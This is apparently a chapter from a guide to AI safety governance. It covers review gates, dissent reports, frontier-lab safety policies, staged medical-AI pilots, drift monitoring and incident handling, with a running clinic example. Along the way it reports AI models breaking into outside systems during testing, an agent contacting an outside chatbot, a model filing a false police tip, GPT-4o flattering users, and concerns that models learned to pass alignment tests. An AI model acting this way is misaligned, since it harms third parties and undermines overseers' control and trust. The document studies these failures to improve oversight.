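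Independence matters because everyone on a project tends to share its assumptions. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic asked both its own stress-testing team and METR to criticise its argument. The internal team had all the information available to the people who wrote the argument, while METR had no financial relationship with the company. Both disputed details but accepted the conclusion. It is good to use both kinds of reviewer because the internal team knows where to look and METR has less to lose by objecting.

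The August report also includes a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, the review contains a reasonable concern about whether training had taught models to do well on the alignment tests. That criticism is useful, but it isn't independent evidence on whether models like Claude can hide their intentions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over the company's board, could have requested a formal outside review of the report but had not done so.

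Giving a reviewer access to the evidence can expose mistakes before the reviewer opens a file. Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts found only three of the four break-ins by its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering material for METR found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The published argument alone would not have led METR to the January incident. METR's later reports gave its main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind them.

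The developer also needs to answer challenges to its safety case. METR can publish an objection, but it can't make Anthropic change a rating or delay a model. Its November review appeared 16 weeks after the date the August report covered, which further limits its influence. A company that wants criticism to affect its decisions has to arrange for it before deciding and commit to replying.

This is easier for the clinic, which already needs at least one outside expert. It should choose someone not paid by the supplier or the project manager, and give that person the hazard log, the test messages and a chance to talk to the nurse alone. Each objection should go into the log with an owner and a deadline before the release gate. If nobody can tell the expert where the 100 hidden messages came from, the clinic should assume in its safety case that the evening check catches nothing.

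## The review that decides whether work goes ahead

The clinic's outside expert has written several objections to the sorter, and someone has to decide whether they are serious enough to stop the release. Before the review, an organisation has to settle who decides, which documents they read and what powers they have. If it leaves any of this vague, projects tend to go ahead simply because nobody stopped them.

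### How a gate works

The project team should send out its papers at least a week before the meeting. For the sorter, this means the safety case, the hazard log, the results of every test (including any the sorter failed), and the expert's objections with the team's replies. Reviewers who first see the argument in the meeting can do little more than ask the team how confident it is.

The head of the clinics chairs the meeting. The other members could be the head of nursing, a clinician who will work from the urgent pile, the outside expert and someone who can represent second-language patients. The project manager answers questions and then leaves, because people criticise a colleague's work less freely when the colleague is in the room.

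The members need more choices than yes and no.

| Outcome | When it fits | What it could mean for the sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports the safety claim | All the clinics start using it |
| Approve with conditions | Staff can control the remaining doubts during use | The clinics start, provided the nurse keeps up the evening check |
| Send back | More work could close a gap | The team runs further tests and returns |
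| Stop | No affordable change would make the risk acceptable, or the use itself is wrong | Receptionists go on sorting by hand |

The sorter isn't ready for approval. Its team can show only that it will delay at most 52 urgent messages a year, and the limit is 35. To meet the limit without counting on the nurse, the sorter must miss no more than 35 of the year's 5,200 urgent messages, or 0.67 percent. Testing it on 444 urgent messages with no misses would show this. The team already has 299, so the board sends the case back for 145 more, which clinicians could find by reading about 14,500 old messages in 40 hours. The sorter fails if it misses even one of the 444, so the extra testing doesn't give it a second chance to pass.

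A board in a hurry might instead approve the sorter only at clinics that together receive 60 percent of the messages. Expected delays would fall to 31 a year, within the limit, but each patient at those clinics would face the same risk as before.

The record should contain the decision, the reasons for it, each member's vote, and the objections the board rejected and why. It should name the exact versions of the sorter and the translation program. It should also state when the approval ends, for example after six months or as soon as the supplier changes the model. The approval should also end if the number of urgent messages rises by a tenth, because the limit is a number of delays and a busier clinic will have more of them.

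### Votes and vetoes

Suppose three reviewers each have a 60 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and each wrongly objects to one sound project in ten. If they judge independently, the voting rule greatly affects how often flawed projects are approved and sound ones are blocked.

| Rule | Flawed projects that pass | Sound projects held up |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 10% |
| Two of three must object | 35% | 3% |
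| Any of the three can veto | 6% | 27% |

A veto makes sense when letting a flawed project through would do much more harm than delaying a sound one. It works best when reviewers can also send a project back, since delaying a quarter of sound projects by a fortnight is tolerable but cancelling them is not. The 6 percent figure is optimistic, because three people who read the same papers and answer to the same chief executive will overlook some of the same flaws.

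Reviewers who can only advise have less power than those who can block a decision. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets recommended against launching Challenger in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* uses this case to argue that four separate groups should each have to approve a risky release, or continued development past a checkpoint. Each group could also halt work immediately in an emergency. Members could still disagree without using the veto. The essay concedes that such a rule is "easy to ignore" if the leaders don't mean it.

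### Why laboratories hold gates before release

A release gate protects the public from a finished product, but models now run programs and use tools during training, so they can do harm before anyone has considered releasing them. A release gate could not have stopped OpenAI's model from breaking into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, or the agent in training from sending questions to an outside chatbot that September.

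Internal deployment brings another danger. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by AI to arise first in systems that AI companies use heavily themselves (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Such a system could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

| Gate | Main danger | Evidence that reviewers can have |
|---|---|---|
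| Before training starts or continues | The model escapes its isolated environment or learns harmful behaviour | Attacks on the isolation, tests of the monitoring, checks of the training tasks, the record of earlier models |
| Before internal deployment | The model misuses its access to code, messages or the next model's training | Tests of the model itself |
| Before release | Users misuse the model, or it makes errors on a large scale | Further tests, and experience from internal use |

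Reviewers have no model to test at the first review, so they mostly examine the precautions around it. They also have to meet again as training progresses, because precautions that are enough to contain the model in the first week may not be enough in the tenth.

Early gates also make it easier to refuse, because the company hasn't yet paid for the training and no customers are waiting.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

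OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The procedure starts with the team that wants to train the model. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, its argument must cover three things:

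- **Training for good behaviour.** Staff and software check the training data. AI agents look for faulty exercises that would let the model earn a high score by cheating, and the team tracks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Isolation.** Testers keep attacking the model's environment and the systems that host it. The company keeps records of everything agents do in a form that no one can alter.
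- **Monitoring.** The monitoring must catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, and each urgent alert has a deadline for a response.

Someone else then writes a *dissent report* describing any flaws they find in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. This is a good rule because it makes criticism somebody's job. Someone assigned to find problems looks careless if they find none, so they have a reason to raise objections that would make a volunteer look like an obstacle the day before a launch.

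The safety argument and the criticism of it go to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety argument and for any incident, and IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that this should count in that leader's performance review. The research head who reviews a run may therefore also want it to go ahead. The veto rule limits the damage, because a biased reviewer can fail to block a bad run but can't override a veto by the head of safety.

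Approval doesn't last if circumstances change. The company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a new problem that could undermine the argument, such as a security hole. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

The automatic pause would not have helped in September's chatbot incident, because it depends on acknowledgement, which only takes the click of a button. A person responded within minutes, but the work ran on for hours. OpenAI's automatic stop for models that reach the internet works better because the work stays stopped while people find out what happened. The clinic could similarly respond to a lost urgent mark by sending all messages to the urgent pile until someone fixes the fault.

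When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them. They describe how the company wants its gates to work, so they aren't evidence that every run since has passed through one.

### Approvals that lapse

OpenAI's governance framework applies to the models it releases. It also covers the risk that some models used internally could evade oversight. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level. When the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and outside experts may contribute.

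Writing these conditions down in advance helps in the same way as fixing a pass mark before a test. A company that has already agreed that a new tool would undermine its reasoning will find it harder to argue later that the tool doesn't matter. The framework gives three examples for models covered by EU law: further training that changes what a model can do, new uses or connections that raise the risk, and a serious incident.

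OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report on the model, but it doesn't promise to withdraw the model in the meantime, so the word "lapse" overstates the consequence. Its training guidelines are stricter, since the affected runs should pause when a new flaw is found. Withdrawing a model that millions of people rely on is more disruptive than pausing a training run, but the company could at least disable the new tool until it finishes the reassessment.

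OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exemption is hard to justify because launch dates slip and people may keep using the old model after the new one arrives.

### Who decides at Anthropic

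As of 2 December, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, as current. Under the policy, internal experts draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and what it means for development and release. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

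The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision only after it has been made, but they must approve the report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. Requiring this extra approval is sensible because any company can use that argument at any time, and it becomes more tempting as rivals become more reckless.

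Anthropic holds a review before internal deployment, and its August risk report has a section on the process. The policy sets no panel or timetable for this review and relies more on disclosure. Once Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In each risk report, due every three to six months, Anthropic must also reconsider whether its past decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable. Publishing mistakes can't undo them, though it should make managers more careful next time.

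At least 200 employees receive the complete risk report, so people who took no part in the review can raise objections. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and they don't have to go through the officer whose decisions they are questioning. If a complaint concerns that officer's conduct, at least one board member must be able to receive it.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay a model that could greatly accelerate AI research only when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace. In other situations, its leaders can still choose to pause, based on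 their judgement of the risks and benefits. A reviewer can therefore no longer settle whether work goes ahead just by showing that a safeguard is missing.

### Google DeepMind and Waymo

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). One of them, Google DeepMind, released the third version of its framework in September 2025. Under this version, the company writes a safety case if tests show that a model has reached a "critical capability level", such as being able to give serious help with a biological attack. An internal governance body has to find the case adequate before general release. The third version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

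Reviewing only models that test above a capability threshold saves effort on models that can't do much harm, but a dangerous model may go unreviewed if the test underestimates its capabilities. OpenAI partly guards against this by treating a model as above the threshold when it can't rule that out.

Waymo's driverless taxis offer a contrast because the company can measure something close to the harm itself. In 2025, its safety researchers published guidelines with twelve criteria for approving new driving software. These include the predicted risk of collisions, how well the software avoids crashes that other road users start, and whether it obeys traffic rules. Because the criteria are separate, a low predicted crash rate can't make up for running red lights.

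Waymo also has a clear standard of comparison. It built a model of a human driver who is never drunk or tired and always watches the road. In a 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona, Waymo calculated that this ideal driver would have prevented 62.5 percent of the crashes and that its own software would have prevented 75 percent. Nobody has an equivalent for chatbots. Reviewers can't count the bad decisions that users made because of a chatbot's advice, and they don't agree on which human adviser to compare it with.

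The clinic's position is more like Waymo's than a frontier laboratory's, because it can count delayed messages and compare the sorter with receptionists. Its board therefore has less excuse for approving a system on general impressions, though it should still consider those impressions, as OpenAI learned in 2025.

### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of the new version praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and on 2 May published a detailed account of the decision to release it.

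The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward in training. People often like to hear that they are right, so these ratings can favour flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the model's tendency to flatter and agree.

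Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company then gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of people who still had the old version. The users with the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing it as a risk. The decision-makers therefore had two sets of favourable results and a vague worry. They chose to launch, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

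A comparison with ten times as many users would only have made the wrong answer look more certain, because flattery was both the fault and a likely reason that users approved of the model. The clinic would make the same mistake if it judged its sorter by how pleased clinicians are with it, since they like a short urgent pile.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that lasted only a few days reached many people.

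The company then changed its review in several ways:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch in the same way as other safety risks.
- Reviewers can block a launch because of testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when the user comparison looks good.
- Someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.
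- OpenAI planned new tests for sycophancy and an early trial for users who volunteer.

The second change addresses the actual failure. A new sycophancy test will catch the same fault next time, but the next fault may have no test, and testers may again notice it before they can measure it. The rule still doesn't specify how much unease should delay a launch. A board could decide to hold any launch when two testers independently report the same feeling, until someone has explained it or built a test for it.

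### When people warn and nobody has to answer

OpenAI's change covered the behaviour of models at launch. A year later, the company had trouble over warnings about its testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing, two employees emailed executives with concerns that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models well enough during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further safeguards.

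*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns. A channel ensures that someone receives a warning but doesn't make anyone respond to its substance, and the people who received these emails were also responsible for the release date. Under the September guidelines, the same concern could go into a dissent report, which the training team must answer and a head of safety can act on.

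This works only if people are willing to write such reports. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of them had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they had followed the company's norms, and they fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. This is one side of a dispute, but whoever is right about the dismissals, staff who are unsure what could get them fired are likely to write cautious dissent reports.

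David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the same time. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he objected to the company's culture, not to a missing rule, because the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. A review gate can help with the rush if reviewers schedule the meeting after the papers are ready. If the launch date is set first, the meeting will take place the day before launch even if the papers are inadequate.

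### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the company's concern about its pace to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

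On 28 September, the day it published its training guidelines, OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models. According to IT之家, it did so because of a growing number of reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. 杨 adds that the company had also delayed the release of GPT-6.1. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI later said that the pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models and was harmful to its competitive position. Including evaluation makes sense, since the July break-in happened during a test.

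Anthropic followed on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

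These cases show that a laboratory's leaders can stop expensive work, but they are weaker evidence that a formal review can. OpenAI paused after a series of incidents, and Amodei announced Anthropic's delay as a decision about the company's pace. Neither company has said that the decision involved a reviewer reading a safety case and refusing to approve it. That may have happened in private. A company that wanted outsiders to trust its reviews could publish how often reviewers have sent work back.

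Anthropic's third measure applies to internal use. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's promise that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it to research how to make future models more capable. This gives people some time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Reece, a software developer, thinks even this short wait would limit a runaway loop of AI improving AI.

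Unlike a review gate, which holds up work until someone approves it, a waiting period ends on a fixed date, whatever people have found by then. Anthropic could combine the two by requiring a signed review on the fourteenth day and holding the model back if the reviewers needed more time.

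## Monitoring, changes and incidents after release

Suppose the clinic's sorter misses none of the 444 urgent messages in its test and the board approves it. The test used last year's messages, so it can't show how the sorter will perform in the next flu season, after the supplier updates the model, or while the evening nurse is on leave. The clinic has to watch for such changes, decide which need a new review, and act quickly if a patient comes to harm.

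### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, an organisation starts with a few closely supervised users and relaxes the supervision as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with an app from Nolla Health that prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The app can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne or oral medicines. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

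| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews each day's prescriptions after the app has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week |

The company describes some details differently, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The company says two physicians approve each early prescription, the second-stage reviews happen at least weekly, and the final sample is 10 percent a month.

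If each patient counts as one trial and the physicians find no errors, the 3/*n* rule puts the error rate below about 3 percent after 100 patients and below 0.6 percent after 500. An error rate of 0.6 percent is probably tolerable for an acne cream but would be alarming for a blood thinner, so much of the pilot's safety comes from choosing a condition where mistakes do little damage.

Nolla has to meet fixed criteria before each move to a new stage: 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. But 100 patients are too few to measure agreement well. Nolla says its app agreed with physicians in over 96 percent of earlier cases. An app with a true rate of 96 percent would fail the 95 percent criterion about one time in five, and an app with a true rate of 92 percent would pass nearly one time in five. The physicians may also agree too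 readily if they see the app's choice before making their own.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how the scoring can make a system look better than it is. Doctronic's app renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the app recommended. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the app, which raised the figure to 97 percent. Because the second physician saw only disputed cases, this check could only raise the score. The state has since started an independent review.

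Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had gone live, and sent a letter calling for its immediate suspension. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Nolla, by contrast, consulted the board before launching.

For the first four weeks, the clinic's staff could keep reading every routine message on the day it arrives, which would take clinicians about 26 hours a week at ten seconds a message. If they found no misses among the roughly 400 urgent messages, the upper limit on the live miss rate would be 0.75 percent, close to what the test on old messages showed.

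### Setting the alarm

At a miss rate of 1 percent, the sorter misses one urgent message a week on average, but chance alone will produce some weeks with none and some with three. If an average week has *m* misses, the chance of exactly *k* is:

*e*⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!

With an average of one miss a week, the chance of four or more in a week is 1.9 percent, so an alarm set at four would give a false alarm about once a year. If the miss rate rose to 3 percent, the alarm would have a 35 percent chance of going off each week, and the clinic would notice after about three weeks. By then the sorter would have missed about nine urgent messages instead of three.

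| Alarm rule | False alarms at a 1% miss rate | Average time to catch a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more misses in a week | One every 12 weeks | Under 2 weeks |
| Four or more | One a year | 3 weeks |
| Five or more | One every 5 years | 5 weeks |
| Running total reaches three | One every 3 years | 3 to 4 weeks |

For the last rule, which statisticians call a *cumulative sum* chart, staff keep a running total. Each week they add the number of misses and subtract two, never letting the total fall below zero. Three weeks with three misses each would set off this alarm, although no single week reached four. The clinic should probably use this rule, because it gives a third as many false alarms as the four-miss rule and is only slightly slower. Fewer false alarms matter because staff who have investigated several tend to take the next alarm less seriously.

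None of these rules would catch a miss rate that stayed at 1 percent all year, which would mean 52 delays when the board's limit is 35. The clinic therefore also needs a twelve-month count of delays and should go back to the board as soon as that count passes 35.

The figures in the table also depend on staff learning about every miss. If they learn about only half, they will see an average of 1.5 misses a week when the miss rate rises to 3 percent, and the four-miss alarm will take about 15 weeks to go off.

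### Finding the misses

Reading a random sample of the routine pile is a slow way to find misses. Reading 500 messages a week takes about 83 minutes, but the pile holds about 9,500, and at a miss rate of 1 percent only one of them is urgent. The reader has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it, so the check would find one miss in about 20 weeks. At a miss rate of 3 percent, it would find one about every six weeks.

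The clinic has to find most misses by looking at what happens to patients later. Suppose the local hospital tells the clinics when their patients arrive as emergencies, and 100 patients a week arrive within a fortnight of sending a message that the sorter labelled routine. Most will have come for unrelated reasons. A clinician can reread all 100 messages in less than two hours, at a minute each. If half of the patients with missed messages end up in the emergency department, rereading them finds one miss every two weeks. Staff can also look for patients who phone or write again about the same complaint, and clinicians can press the "should have been urgent" button in their inbox.

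Outcomes take time to appear, so an alarm based on them will sound a week or two late. Outcome records also leave out patients who recovered on their own, went to another hospital or gave up.

The clinic can estimate how many misses it hasn't found by comparing two sources. Suppose that in a year clinicians report 20 misses with the button, hospital records show 15, and six appear in both, so staff know of 29. Clinicians reported six of the 15 misses in the hospital records, or 40 percent. If they reported 40 percent of all misses, there were about 50 in total, including about 21 that staff haven't found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if serious cases tend to appear in both sources, which seems likely, so the clinic should treat 50 as a minimum.

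### Measuring drift

*Drift* is a change in a system's inputs, or in what the right output would be, that makes earlier test results less reliable. Measuring drift gives quicker warnings than tracking outcomes, because nobody has to find out what the right outputs were, such as which messages were urgent.

The clinic already counts flagged messages for second-language patients, and it can do the same for all patients. The sorter normally flags about 500 messages a week in total, and random variation alone should rarely take that number below 435 or above 565.

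Banks often use the *population stability index* to check whether people applying for credit still resemble the people a scoring model learned from. An analyst sorts cases into categories and adds up, over all the categories:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

By convention, a population stability index under 0.1 counts as stable and one over 0.25 as a major change. Suppose 50 percent of a clinic's messages used to be about appointments, 30 percent about prescriptions and 20 percent about symptoms. In January the shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. Appointments add 0.022 to the index, prescriptions nothing and symptoms 0.041, for a total of 0.06. This counts as stable, yet the share of messages about symptoms has risen by half, and clinicians may be falling behind on urgent ones. The clinic should set its own limits based on what its staff can handle.

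A drift measure can also stay at zero while the sorter gets worse. If a new virus starts with a mild headache, patients may write about headaches as they did before, but some of those messages now need a quick reply. And a large drift may be harmless, for instance if a billing error fills the inbox with questions about invoices. So a drift alarm is a reason to reread some messages, but the absence of one isn't evidence that the sorter is safe.

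A supplier may also change a rented model without telling the clinic. To detect this, staff can send the same 200 old messages through a test copy every night and compare the answers with the previous night's. The clinic first has to measure how much the answers normally vary from night to night.

### Deciding which changes need a new review

The board's approval ends when the supplier changes the model, but a full review of every small update would soon overwhelm the reviewers, so the clinic can decide in advance how to handle each kind of change.

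| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A security patch to the messaging software | Repeat the 200 messages and the test for lost urgent marks |
| A new version of the model or the translation program | Repeat the release tests, then ask the board |
| A new cut-off that flags fewer messages | Repeat the release tests, then ask the board |
| Parents start writing about their children | New hazard analysis and a full review |
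| Managers end the nurse's evening check | Ask the board |

The last change involves no new software, so an IT department's change procedure would probably miss it, even though it removes a safeguard the board may have relied on.

Small changes to a cut-off also matter. Doctronic's physicians thought that 31 percent of the app's refusals to renew were too cautious, and a founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the 91 percent agreement rate came from the stricter setting. A looser setting would add the doubtful cases, on which physicians are most likely to disagree with the app, so Utah's first result can't be carried over to it without another round of review.

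The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to approve some changes before they happen. A company that sells a medical device normally needs the agency's permission again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, the law has let the company include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application. The FDA's guidance for software that uses AI asks for three parts:

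- **A description of the changes.** The company lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining on data from a new type of scanner.
- **A protocol.** This covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and send it to users, with the criteria it must meet.
- **An impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

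Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If a new version fails the criteria, the company can't release it under the plan. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so if the device is software for reading adults' scans, the company can't use the plan to adapt it for children's scans.

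The clinic's board could apply the same idea to routine retraining by approving quarterly retraining on newly labelled messages, provided that each version gets through 444 fresh urgent messages without a miss. If the supplier offered monthly updates, the clinic could not test every version, because 444 urgent messages take more than four weeks to arrive and clinicians would spend about 123 hours reading 44,400 messages to find them.

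Utah's arrangement with Nolla gives the company less freedom to change its own methods. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval signed by all the parties for any amendment to the company's plan, and it bars Nolla from offering services the plan doesn't mention. The company's terms of service also can't disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the app's output, so it has a financial reason to find errors early. But a state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA permission. The clinic's lawyers should ask the same about the sorter.

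### Eleven months without filters

Monitoring can fail unnoticed, because a monitor that is switched off produces no alarms. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for example, were off for eleven months in conversations with the contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had unfiltered access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the attackers it places in its lowest tier for biological weapons.

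The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached the people who review suspicious conversations.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the users had written in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. This is fairly reassuring, although the result depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises a dangerous question. Anthropic could run this search only because it had kept the raw transcripts, so the clinic should keep every message along with the sorter's answer and version number.

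Some simple checks would probably have exposed the gap within days. Staff could have sent a known dangerous request through every route into the model and confirmed that the filter blocked and recorded it. They could also have compared the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the filter examined, since a difference of 400,000 a day is hard to overlook. Red-teamers were using these platforms to ask for dangerous material, so the lack of alarms was suspicious.

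Messages also reach the clinic by several routes, including the website, the phone app and relatives' accounts. Every morning, a program could send an invented message about a heart attack through each route and check that it appears in the urgent pile within five minutes.

### Working through an incident

Suppose the translation program's supplier releases an update on a Thursday and it starts to drop symptoms. The clinic's response might go like this.

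| When | Step | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Detect | A nurse notices that all three misses reported since Friday were translated messages |
| Monday, 9:30 | Contain | The manager sends every translated message to the urgent pile |
| Monday and Tuesday | Notify | Clinicians reread the routine messages translated since Thursday and call patients who need care; the manager tells the supplier |
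| That week | Find causes | The IT manager saves the faulty version, compares it with the old one and asks why no test caught the change |
| The week after | Update the hazard log | The team adds the causes, new safeguards and new tests, each with an owner |

OpenAI has a similar procedure for its models. It expects to hear of incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff assess an incident's severity, contain it, investigate its cause and extent, and work on longer-term solutions. They hold a retrospective "if needed". The clinic should hold one after every serious incident, because the people deciding whether to hold it may be the ones who made the mistakes.

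Detection times varied widely in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's monitoring spotted its agent's messages to an outside chatbot within 15 minutes, while Anthropic took until August to find a January break-in, one of four by its models. Each run in those break-ins lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a monitor that could block actions as they happened would have had hours to intervene, whereas a later search could only establish what had gone wrong.

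Containment shouldn't depend on the model stopping itself. In one of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the episode, it usually carried on. Keeping the old version available also makes a fault much easier to contain. OpenAI, for example, restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day.

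The main weakness in the handling of the false police tip was late notification. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found that it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

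The delay was therefore closer to three months than two. It did little harm in this case, but if an investigator had received the tip, the police could have spent weeks following it up while Anthropic had the explanation. Organisations should record when an incident happened, when someone discovered it and when they told the people affected, because the total delay doesn't show whether the company was slow to discover the incident or slow to tell those affected.

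Anthropic disclosed the tip in a report on its models' unintended behaviour, along with a case in which a model submitted forms on another government website instead of stopping before submitting them. It attributes most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction when a task can't be completed as given. That may not explain the false tip as well. An agent told to carry out tasks on random live websites is likely to submit a form eventually, so the assignment looks like a hazard. Listing "submit this form" among the agent's commands in a hazard analysis would have led analysts to consider what happens when the agent gives that command on the wrong site. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September.

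### Finding the causes

The first explanation of an incident is often too simple. On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have attacked real systems while believing everything was simulated. The evidence was that they had written this in their reasoning.

Researchers then changed the evidence in the transcripts and ran the models again. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed single results from the incident, without the preceding steps, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted evidence in whichever way allowed it to continue, and that the company shouldn't have made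 such strong claims about the model's beliefs. An early report can avoid such claims by describing what happened and leaving the reasons open.

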